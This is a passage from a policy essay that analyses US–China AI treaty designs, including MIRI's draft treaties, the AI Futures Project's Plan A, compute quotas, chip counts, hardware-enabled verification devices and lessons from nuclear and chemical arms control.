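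This design makes the two countries exactly equal to each other. Neither can be outvoted, and only council members fund the budget. Each also receives everything the technical body learns, unfiltered, and can compare it with its own intelligence. Under the book's draft, by contrast, the agency would keep the details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. An American president could defend the November version in the Senate more easily, because American security would not depend on the competence or honesty of international officials.

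But the veto also lets the two states most able to hide a large project refuse the inspection meant to find it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 council members vote to stop it. The book's draft instead requires eight votes in favour, and the November draft requires the consent of both the United States and China. If American intelligence found signs of a hidden data centre in Sichuan, China could lawfully block the visit, although a refusal would look suspicious and the United States could respond outside the council. American inspectors would already be present at China's declared data centres, but challenge inspections are meant for undeclared ones.

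Deadlock is a further danger because a fixed limit gets weaker as methods improve, so a government that wanted looser rules would only have to withhold its consent. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued through two years of deadlock, a permitted training run would achieve as much as one nine times larger had at the start. The draft also restricts research to slow such progress, but the council would also have to agree on what that restriction covers.

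### Who loses status

The change from 15 seats to two most visibly demotes Britain, France and Russia, which lose permanent seats. All other states lose the chance to be elected. The two council members may invite others to debate and show them secret information, but the guests cannot vote. The council can expand, but each new member would bring another veto, so the United States and China would have good reason to keep it small.

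The United States and China would also have considerable power inside other countries. If a French laboratory wanted to train a medium-sized model, below the level that the treaty bans, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve the run in writing. If a Dutch company wanted to sell chipmaking machines to South Korea, both council members would have to agree. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. France could request a challenge inspection in Texas, but it could not vote on whether to hold one.

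Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), this treaty would divide states into two classes. Under the NPT, the five nuclear powers kept weapons that they denied to others, whereas the ban on large training runs would bind American and Chinese companies as strictly as French ones. The inequality here is in the procedure for changing the rules, and Albin and Druckman's research suggests that procedural inequality matters too. India or Brazil could reasonably object to obeying rules that the United States and China can rewrite. They might still find the treaty easier to defend at home than the NPT, because the most powerful states would be giving up the most.

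Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already treats itself as bound by the NPT's principles without belonging to the treaty, and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggest something similar for AI. Taiwan would then have most of a party's duties but no formal rights, even though the treaty could hardly work without Taiwan. Its actual influence would depend on how much Washington was willing to argue for it.

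### States that stay outside

A deal between two countries could not hold for long if others were free to build what it banned. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Both MIRI drafts therefore reserve large stocks of AI chips for parties to the treaty and presume that exporters will refuse sales to anyone else. Outsiders would keep some access to AI because they could still rent computing power in member countries, under monitoring.

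*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes much further in an article on "protective actions". If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence, a party may sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The party should first try sanctions and other measures, except in an emergency. It must publicly explain its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory or use the action to change a government. The council reviews each action afterwards by majority vote, so even a permanent member could face censure.

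Every party has the same right to take such action, but few have the means. The United States and China could destroy a data centre on another continent, but Luxembourg could not. The article's legal basis is also open to challenge. A treaty cannot bind states that have not consented to it, so the article relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one, however dangerous.

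A legal dispute over self-defence could then affect the treaty's own members. If a country joined because others had threatened to bomb its data centres, it could later argue that Article 52 of the Vienna Convention made its consent void. Its case would depend on whether the threat was lawful. Denying chips to outsiders raises no such problem, because Article 52 covers only force.

### Plan A and equal exposure

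The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote Plan A as a year-by-year story and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did nothing, but they act and delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed some of the text, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

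In Alexander's account, a wise American president offers China joint regulation in the late 2020s, after several alarming incidents. The two countries take control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side can audit. According to Rodriguez and Cox in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, national regulators supervise their own companies and each country verifies what the other is doing. There is no global regulator, so a Chinese company would take orders only from Beijing, which removes one likely objection from a government that dislikes foreign authority over its citizens.

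From the early 2030s, companies in both countries train stronger models under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the middle of the decade, when AI is about as able as the best human experts, they pause and use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe. Other countries become observers who barely vote. In return they get access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion "a nice gesture" and doubts that it is strictly necessary. This underestimates countries such as the Netherlands and South Korea, because the chip supply depends on their factories.

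The project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the rest. The same detection rate would leave the two sides unequally secure. If State A has 10 million H100-equivalents and State B has 2 million, A would have 150,000 undetected and B would have 30,000. B would have to worry about a secret project five times as large as A would, so it could fairly ask for more thorough searches in A's territory than A makes in B's.

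Plan A relies on both inspection and what the project calls mutually assured compute destruction to keep the United States and China in the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains the arrangement. The United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips in Mongolia run only while China sends encrypted "continue" messages, and those in Canada need the same messages from the United States. If either country catches the other breaking the deal, it can stop sending the messages and destroy the other's data centres.

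The American plan of 1946 to spread dangerous nuclear plants among countries is a partial precedent for Plan A, but it would have let a country that cheated keep the plants it seized, while a country that cheats under Plan A loses its chips.

Equal exposure can also have unequal effects. If both sides destroyed everything, A would lose 10 million units and B only 2 million, and they would start again from rough equality. B might then see mutual destruction as a way to wipe out A's lead while losing only a fifth as much. Whether B would benefit depends on who could rebuild faster, and a country with the best chip factories on its side might soon be ahead again. The more a country's economy relied on AI, the more it would fear an interruption. Rodriguez and Cox note that only 8 per cent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario, so a few days without "continue" messages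 would be a national emergency.

### Objections to the deal

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A contains only half a deal. Plan A covers in detail how to make computing visible and the threat of mutual destruction, but has almost nothing on how the two governments would settle a disagreement. Suppose American engineers judge a new model safe and want to raise the ceiling, while Chinese engineers want another year of tests. The two countries are supposed to move together, so presumably the more cautious one prevails. But a joint ceiling does not settle whether an odd power-meter reading counts as a violation, or how much wealth the observers should receive. Without a procedure for deciding such questions, the country that would suffer less from a breakdown is likely to get its way.

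A defender could answer that great powers rarely accept a judge on such matters. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission that could discuss complaints about missiles but not rule on them. The consensus rule in the November 2025 draft would also leave most disputes between the two countries to bargaining. But AI would leave much less time for bargaining. Soviet missile silos took years to build, while a dispute over what a million chips are doing may need an answer the same day. The two governments would at least have to agree in advance on what happens while they argue, such as switching off the disputed machines.

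Forethought's essay examines what happens if the deal fails suddenly. Plan A deliberately slows improvements in algorithms while the number of chips keeps growing. Those chips are "dry tinder", because a country that broke out of the deal could use a huge stock of them to improve its algorithms very fast. Forethought gives the example of a world that, without a treaty, would have had a 10 per cent risk of extinction and too little computing power for a runaway advance. In that world, the treaty could cause the runaway advance it was meant to prevent. Plan A's answer is the threat to destroy the chips, so the scheme depends on that threat being believable and carried out in time.

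One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred to restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow algorithmic progress, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. Fewer chips would leave less computing power available for a runaway acceleration in AI progress, but would also reduce the income that governments could share with countries outside the agreement.

Another commenter there wanted to keep new research secret, with Chinese and American officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. A reader replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient algorithm and could each run it in secret. One of the scenario's authors added that limits on publication would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Plan A would instead require openness about the ideas behind AI. That would give outside countries and citizens more information to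 judge the two governments' claims that a model is safe, but it may also enable them to build their own models.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, accepts that cooperation with China is possible but thinks the plan confuses what governments can observe with what they would agree to. Verification can show that a rival is keeping its promises, but it doesn't give the rival a reason to continue. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though they are sovereign states. Either could refuse, demand a lot in return or threaten to expel its guests, much as France withheld fuel from Iran's share in the Eurodif plant.

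Friedman thinks exposed data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear powers hide missiles in submarines so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack and need not fire first. A data centre in Mongolia cannot be hidden, so a government that feared losing its chips might strike first or try to seize them, and a false alarm could lead to their rapid destruction. The "continue" messages reduce this danger somewhat, because a suspicious government could stop the chips for an hour and restart them if it had made a mistake. But they also make it easier to use the power to stop the chips in other disputes. China could threaten a pause over Taiwan, and the United States could do the same over trade.

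### Whether a tie favours the country behind

Astral Codex Ten says China might accept Plan A because its leaders share American fears about losing control of AI and disrupting society, and because China is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Scher and colleagues likewise list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. If the country behind gains most from a tie, American critics will ask why the United States should offer one.

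Whether the leader gains from an equal treaty depends on how dangerous the race is and how likely the leader is to win it. Suppose the future is worth 100 in total, the winner of the race takes all of it, and a catastrophe leaves both countries with nothing. A treaty that splits the future equally and lowers the risk of catastrophe to 5 per cent is worth 47.5 to each country. If the race carries a 30 per cent risk and the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 0.7 × 60, or 42, to the leader and 28 to its rival. Both countries gain from the treaty, though the rival gains much more. The table applies the same calculation to other cases.

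| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to leader and rival | Leader's share under treaties that both prefer to racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 42 and 28 | 44–71% |
| 30% | 80% | 56 and 14 | 59–85% |
| 10% | 60% | 54 and 36 | 57–62% |
| 10% | 80% | 72 and 18 | 76–81% |

An equal split satisfies the leader only in the first case. In the other three, a treaty can still benefit both countries, but the leader has to receive more than half. The risk of about 10 per cent that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts would therefore justify a treaty between selfish governments, but not an equal split.

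The calculation is crude. The loser of a race would probably keep something. If the winner took 70 and the loser 30, racing at a 10 per cent risk and a 60 per cent chance of winning would be worth 48.6 to the leading country, almost the same as the tie. A government might also care far more about its people's survival than about its share of power. The two governments may also disagree about the numbers. One that thinks it is sure to win and that the danger is exaggerated will see the tie as a concession to its rival.

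None of these drafts would make the two countries fully equal in AI. Plan A sets the same ceiling on what each country's models can do, but State A could still run five times as many copies as State B because it has more chips. The MIRI drafts also let owners keep their chips and go on running existing models. The leader would lose its advantage in developing stronger models but keep much of its advantage in running models. None of the drafts would need a clause ranking the two countries, which matters if China cares about equality of rights as much as its diplomats claim.

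China would surely notice the gap in chips, and the gap could grow. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which the American economy expands by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent. After ten years the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would have risen by a factor of 1.25¹⁰, or about nine, even though both countries had obeyed the same ceiling. In the scenario the governments therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that all sides monitor. They would still have to decide how much each country could build in its zones, which would reopen the argument about ratios.

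The leader could also accept other concessions. China could guarantee supplies of rare earths, punish companies that copy American models, or buy American chips for its monitored data centres. Unequal powers have traded one kind of advantage for another before. In 1922 Japan accepted fewer battleships partly because the United States promised not to fortify its western Pacific bases. The November 2025 draft also offers the United States a veto over the world's AI rules, which it would keep even if it lost its technological lead.

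The value of the veto to Washington depends on how long its lead would otherwise last. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead in data centres fragile, because power grids, permits and local opposition are slowing construction while China mobilises to catch up. If that is right, the United States has reason to bargain soon. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours extending the lead over China to gain time and leverage, and speeding up work on verification so that agreements become possible. A longer lead would give the United States more power to obtain a treaty but less reason to accept the equal terms that China demands. In the example with a 30 per cent risk, raising the leader's chance of winning from 60 to 80 per cent raises the smallest share it should accept from 44 to 59 per cent.

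## 2023–2026: equal permitted uses of shared compute

Under the draft treaties, American and Chinese laboratories would face the same training limit, but the United States would still have several times as many chips. Equality could mean that both countries have the same permitted uses of monitored chips, the same quantity of compute, or the same access to a common pool, regardless of who paid for the hardware. The existing drafts provide for the same permitted uses, which requires the smallest concession from the United States and leaves the gap in chips almost unchanged. Equal quantities would require either deep American cuts or a large transfer of computing power to China.

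### One list for every party

Miotti's 2023 compute cap set the same thresholds for every party, to be lowered as algorithms improved. In 2025 an opinion article in the South China Morning Post proposed a treaty that would restrict AI only when models came close to posing a global threat, and presented equality as one of the deal's attractions. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge which models were safe, and governments would enforce the verdicts through their control of computing power. The article argued that after a deal this control could operate "on equal terms", in place of the hardware controls that Washington imposes alone. It did not say whether equal terms would extend to the number of chips.

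*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the most detailed list. Its draft treaty sorts training runs by size and sets a lower cap on post-training, the further training that adapts a finished model. The last column of the table shows how long a single H100 chip would take to do the computation in each row at 40 per cent of its peak speed.

| Training run | Rule for every party | Time on one H100 |
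|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about 10 months |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; the agency may monitor or pause it | 10 months to 80 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned without a special exemption | More than 80 years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned without a special exemption | More than 8 years |

A developer in the middle band would have to hand over its training code and let the agency's staff examine its data under supervision. If the agency did not reply within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, but the agency could extend its review as often as it liked. Two-thirds of the council, or ten members if all 15 voted, could exempt safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other work the director-general considered safe. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the technical body in the November 2025 version could authorise narrow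 safety or medical runs.

The same permitted uses would benefit some parties more than others. The book's draft counts any further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training, so the owner of a powerful model could keep adapting it in runs of up to 10²³ FLOP. A company without one could train a new model with at most 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Better methods might let a new model match those two, but probably not the strongest models already in use.

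To stop parties from hiding chips, the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would make each party declare every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and accept continuous monitoring there. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The book's notes include a calculation that such a cluster, running at half its peak speed in a faster 8-bit number format, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. A lower threshold would leave less room for cheating, but according to the notes, clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. The American rule on rented chips, by comparison, starts at about 760 H100s.

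The parties would share rules and supervision but not computing power. Companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, whereas the American plan of 1946 would have given an international authority ownership of dangerous atomic plants. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a larger monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

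For China, the rules on trade might be the most valuable part of the treaty. The book's draft would deny AI chips to outsiders, but it includes a presumption that the agency will approve chip sales between parties. That presumption would not oblige anyone to sell, and Washington could join the treaty and keep its own export licences unless the negotiators dealt with them separately. Sales of chipmaking machines between parties would have no such presumption. The agency would first assess the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the treaty. This test would apply to any buyer, but American officials would raise it against China.

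### How many chips each country has

In 2025 the usual estimate of the American lead over China in AI compute was five to one. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put 75 per cent of advanced AI chips in the United States and 15 per cent in China as of 2024, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found the same shares among the world's AI supercomputers. The gap now looks wider, at roughly seven to one. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including China's own chips. Some of the increase may come from the change of method.

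The ratio also depends on whether one counts the chips in a country, the chips its companies own or the chips they can use:

| What is counted | United States | China | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | 72% | 10% | 7:1 |
| Chips its companies own | Over 70% | Just over 5% | 14:1 |
| Chips its companies can use, including rented and smuggled ones | At most 86% | 14% | At most 6:1 |

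The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and describe the end of 2025. The American figure covers only the five largest cloud and internet companies, and the Chinese one leaves out smuggled chips. The last row uses ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though it could be anywhere from 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of some 20 million worldwide. Chinese companies rent about a million of these from data centres abroad, many in Southeast Asia.

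A treaty that gave each country a quota would have to choose one of these counts. Both governments might prefer to count by location, because each could then build or rent in Malaysia without using up its quota, but such a limit would restrict them little. Counting by use would come closest to measuring what each country can do, but it would require every cloud company to know who its customers really were. ChinaTalk found that the big American cloud companies would not reveal how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms.

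Smuggling makes it harder to agree on a starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, around a third of the country's compute. China would gain by declaring them under a frozen ratio, because a larger starting stock would bring a larger permanent share, but would gain by hiding them under an equal quota that it already filled. Under either rule, Chinese companies that declared smuggled chips would be admitting to purchases that broke American law, so an honest count would probably need an amnesty.

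The unit of measurement is also a problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and warns that real performance can differ. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, has low arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk counts the roughly 1.5 million H20s China bought as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents, but says the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. The draft treaties restrict training and mostly allow companies to run existing models, so a quota in H100-equivalents could badly understate China's capacity for permitted work.

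Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on scenarios for Europe, uses Epoch AI's ownership data and finds that China has about 11 per cent of the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts. That is about twice its share measured by speed, presumably in large part because its chips use more power for the same work.

### What each kind of equality would cost

Suppose the United States has 7 million H100-equivalents and China has 1 million. These round numbers keep the seven-to-one ratio but understate the real totals, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations a year. A training run at the 10²⁴-operation limit therefore takes about 80 chip-years, or 80 chips for a year or 960 for a month.

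The table shows how many such runs each country could complete in a year if it used its chips for nothing else. It also shows how quickly each could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, if it broke the treaty and could make all its chips work together.

| Arrangement | Chips, US and China | Permitted runs a year, US and China | Days to a banned run, US and China |
|---|---|---|---|
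| Same list of uses, no limit on chips | 7 million and 1 million | 87,500 and 12,500 | 4 and 29 |
| Equal quotas of 1 million | 1 million each | 12,500 each | 29 each |
| Ratio frozen at 7:1 | 7 million and 1 million at first | 87,500 and 12,500 at first | 4 and 29 at first |
| Pool of 8 million, split evenly | 4 million each | 50,000 each | 7 each |

Under the same list of permitted uses, both countries would give up large training runs but keep all their chips. The United States could still carry out seven times as many permitted runs. That advantage would matter less for building stronger models, because seven models at the limit do not add up to one model seven times as large, than for running finished models, which would be the chips' main use.

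Equal quotas would make the United States switch off 6 million chips, or 86 per cent of its stock, while China kept all of its chips running. American negotiators would find it almost impossible to win support for this at home. But this is the safest of the four arrangements, because either country would need about a month to complete the banned run, giving inspectors longer to notice.

Under a frozen ratio, China gives up the chance to catch up, as Japan did with its battleships. The absolute gap would also widen as both countries' stocks grew. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If both stocks grew at that rate, the American lead would rise from 6 million H100-equivalents to 37.5 million in two years. Freezing the stocks instead would prevent this, but would make the inequality look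 permanent.

Splitting the pool evenly would transfer the use of 3 million chips from the United States to China, giving China four times as much computing power as before. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, that hardware would cost some $94 billion. China could pay rent, which would make the pool look less like a gift, but the United States would still be helping its main rival run AI on a much larger scale. Neither MIRI draft includes an even split.

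An easier alternative would be an equal ceiling of 7 million for both countries, which would require no immediate cuts. Without imports, China could not use most of its allowance for years. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Japan asked for a common naval limit of this kind in 1934, when the United States could easily have outbuilt it. Beijing might accept the ceiling as recognition of its equal rights, but if Washington kept its export controls, Chinese officials could fairly say that the right was of little use.

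National totals also exaggerate what one project could do. In the United States, rival companies divide the chips among themselves. *Why America Wins* forecast that the leading American project would have 15–20 per cent of the world's compute in 2026–27, while China might gather 10 per cent into one national project. On those figures, the largest American project would have at most twice the compute of the largest Chinese one. The four-day figure in the table is therefore a theoretical minimum, and China might need less time than the United States to combine its chips.

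### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

A government that leaves an ordinary treaty can immediately start a training run the treaty banned. *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a way to prevent this. A small security processor would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or block certain uses, such as continuing a training run beyond 10²⁴ FLOP. If anyone tried to tamper with the device, it would disable itself.

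The processor would accept new rules only if all the participating states, or a large share of them, had signed the update cryptographically. A government could still leave the agreement, but its existing chips would remain bound by the old rules. To avoid those rules, it would have to manufacture new chips without the device, which would give its rivals time to respond. A weaker state's say in the rules would therefore not depend on a stronger state's goodwill.

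Aarne and Petrie consider several ways to use these devices to preserve a balance of power:

- **A cap on each training run** is relatively feasible, but better algorithms would let countries do more within it.
- **A cap on each country's total compute** would not need the devices at all, because governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre.
- **A cap on what models can do** would come closer to equal power. It would need tests that a determined government could not fool, and nobody has such tests yet.
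- **Shared models** would let the country behind run its rival's best model privately on its own chips. The devices would stop it from copying the model, and the owner could not take the model back.
- **A mutual veto** would let each side disable much of the other's compute, as Plan A's "continue" messages would.

Shared models may be the most promising of these for a treaty between unequal powers, because the leader could keep its chips and the follower would still benefit from the leader's research. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that the devices could easily enforce sharing without a trusted third party, and expect states to rely on an ordinary promise, perhaps with a market price for access. China would still have fewer chips to run the shared model on.

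The country ahead would probably prefer to offer less. It could promise that its AI would not threaten others' sovereignty, for example by forgoing systems that could neutralise their nuclear weapons, and otherwise keep its lead. Aarne and Petrie call this a sovereignty guarantee. But nobody can list in advance every invention that might defeat a nuclear deterrent, and by the time one appeared, the country ahead could be far richer and better armed. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the country behind to press for a balance of power early, while it still has military and economic leverage.

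Neither side would trust devices that the other had built alone. One solution is to put two security processors in every device, one from each bloc, and lock the chip if their outputs disagree. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the duplication might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. Factories would also need guards from both sides. If inspectors took apart one finished device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices.

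The most serious danger is a hidden flaw in the devices. If one government discovered how to bypass them, the requirement that everyone consent to new rules, which protects the weaker party from the stronger, would also let that government block the fix by refusing to sign the update. Its own chips could then break the rules while every other country's chips still followed them.

None of this is ready for a treaty. The notes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop devices secure against governments that would face serious consequences if caught, and report no significant progress more than a year later. Fitting the devices to existing chips might then take another year or two. Friedman adds that, by Plan A's own assessment, many of the verification systems it needs do not exist.

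Until then, the book's draft would rely on inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. If these could not show that a chip was being used within the rules, its owner would have to switch it off. This rule could affect countries unequally despite sounding impartial, because if inspectors learned to monitor Nvidia's chips before Huawei's, China would have to switch off more of its own hardware.

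### Military computers

The book's draft says that the agency should adjust its inspections to a cluster's importance for national security. Both governments would probably try to turn this into an exemption, since neither wants foreigners inspecting the computers it uses to plan wars. Exempting 5 per cent of each country's chips would give the United States 350,000 unmonitored H100-equivalents and China 50,000. The American chips could complete the banned 10²⁷ run in 83 days, while the Chinese chips would need about 19 months.

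An exemption of 50,000 chips for each country would remove that inequality. It would cover 5 per cent of China's stock and 0.7 per cent of America's. But even 50,000 chips could finish a training run a hundred times the legal limit in about two months, so a military exemption large enough to be useful would defeat the training ban unless some inspection still applied. Aarne and Petrie suggest that hardware devices might verify military facilities without exposing their secrets. They also warn that a chip could hardly detect whether the drone it controls is delivering packages or dropping bombs.

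### Better algorithms and better chips

Equal limits on training would not stop the country with more chips from improving its methods faster. Its engineers could test more ideas, and it could use more AI systems for research. Aarne and Petrie think this feedback could continue even under a cap on the size of each training run. Permitting both countries the same uses would not reduce this advantage, though equal quotas would narrow it.

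The MIRI drafts try to address this by restricting the research itself. The book's version restricts research on better ways to train frontier models, training methods for scattered or consumer hardware, and advances in making AI chips. The restriction on chip research could favour the United States and its partners, because Taiwan can already make chips that Chinese factories cannot. If a Chinese company worked out how to reproduce a process that Taiwan has used for years, the agency would have to decide whether this was a forbidden advance. China could complain, as India did about the test-ban treaty, that everyone was being told to stop just after the leaders had finished their own work.

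Consumer electronics could also undermine a quota. Plan A exempts ordinary computers and games consoles because their production is not growing as fast as that of AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if consumer hardware production were on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might have to redesign these chips so they could not train AI, or introduce tradable permits. Someone would have to allocate the first permits, which would reopen the dispute between countries over shares.

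### Who decides what is permitted

A limit in FLOP is easy to state, but deciding which uses to permit also takes judgement. A model trained to design vaccines may help someone design a virus, so a government could sincerely oppose a medical exemption or cite the danger as an excuse to hold back a rival's drug industry. The book's draft would require both the director-general's opinion and ten votes in the council. In the November version, the United States and China could each block the other's exemptions. That makes the two equal, but it could leave a Brazilian company waiting because of a dispute between them.

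Some technical rules would involve similar choices. The agency could limit how fast chips exchange data or perform calculations, to distinguish running old models from training new ones. These limits would also slow some lawful work, and the country whose industry depended on that work would lose more. Friedman argues that every monitoring system requires trust, because the parties must accept somebody's baseline figures and classification of what the chips are doing.

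### Countries without chips

The same list of permitted uses gives very little to a country without AI compute. According to Epoch AI, countries other than the United States and China together have about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 assumes that in 2031 Europe will have about 5 per cent and the remaining countries about 11 per cent. Scher and colleagues suggest that access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses could encourage states with little compute to join, but they do not say how much access each would receive.

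Even a small common pool could give this promise some practical value. If the United States and China set aside 5 per cent of the 8 million chips in the example, 190 other countries could share 400,000, or about 2,100 each. A country could use its share for about 26 training runs a year at the 10²⁴ limit, though it would more probably run existing models in its schools and hospitals. The two powers would give up a modest amount of compute, and neither would have to hand hardware to the other.

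Users would still depend on the host, which could end their access to computing power by cutting the connection. By contrast, a country that buys from the uranium bank in Kazakhstan takes delivery of the uranium. Spreading the pool over several host countries would reduce the risk of losing access. Keeping some of the chips on the users' own territory, with the kind of security processor that Aarne and Petrie describe, would also reduce it, but inspectors would then have many more places to visit.

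## 2023–2026: which arms-control norms carry over to AI

Draft AI treaties take many of their norms from older agreements, including inspections from the nuclear and chemical treaties and phased schedules from the ozone treaty. AI meets only some of the conditions under which those norms worked. Inspectors can count chips much as they once counted missiles, but they can't examine advanced models without learning a great deal beyond what they need to check. AI also advances so fast that a rule based on today's ranking of countries could be out of date within a year or two.

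### The argument over the nuclear comparison

McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, reported that experts were divided in early 2024. Some thought nuclear history could guide governments facing an unfamiliar danger, while others thought it would distract them from writing new rules for a technology with few precedents. McNamara favoured using the comparison more broadly, including the Cold War idea of graduated reciprocation, in which one side makes a small concession and waits for the other to match it. This suits unequal powers fairly well because neither has to accept a ratio of capabilities, but either can stop at any step.

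The sceptics have since made a more precise case. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from Perry World House and the RAND Corporation. Nuclear plants are separate from the rest of the economy, so an inspector inside one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector with access to an advanced model's algorithms and training data might learn both military and commercial secrets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while methods for looking inside neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

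Defenders answer that inspectors should look at the hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early. It also cites Sastry and colleagues, who point out that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain.

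The two camps are partly discussing different treaties. If a treaty permitted any safe model, inspectors would have to predict what a model might do, which nobody can do reliably. Under a compute cap, they would only have to establish how much computation a training run had used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses training compute as a proxy for this reason, and explicitly assumes that governments strongly want an agreement. The proxy is imperfect, since a better training method could make a small run dangerous.

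### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe had set out their general theory in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost every technology has military and civilian uses, they note, yet governments have managed to limit some technologies. Vaynman and Volpe look at how easily outsiders can distinguish the military version from the civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors must look. They also look at how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines what else the inspectors will see. Technologies that are hard to distinguish and widely used fall into what they call the "dead zone", where adequate inspection reveals too much.

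They tested the theory on 24 weapon technologies. Some, such as rockets, changed category over time, which gives 29 cases:

| Military and civilian versions | Extent of use | Cases | Cases with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology, early rockets |
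| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

The one agreement in the bottom row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

Rockets show how a technology can become easier to limit by treaty. When the superpowers discussed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles. The United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stood on well-known surface pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and SALT became possible. Coe and Vaynman had credited better satellites for this, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles and space rockets had also become easier to tell apart.

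By contrast, three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. From the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. In the talks, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans regarded as civilian.

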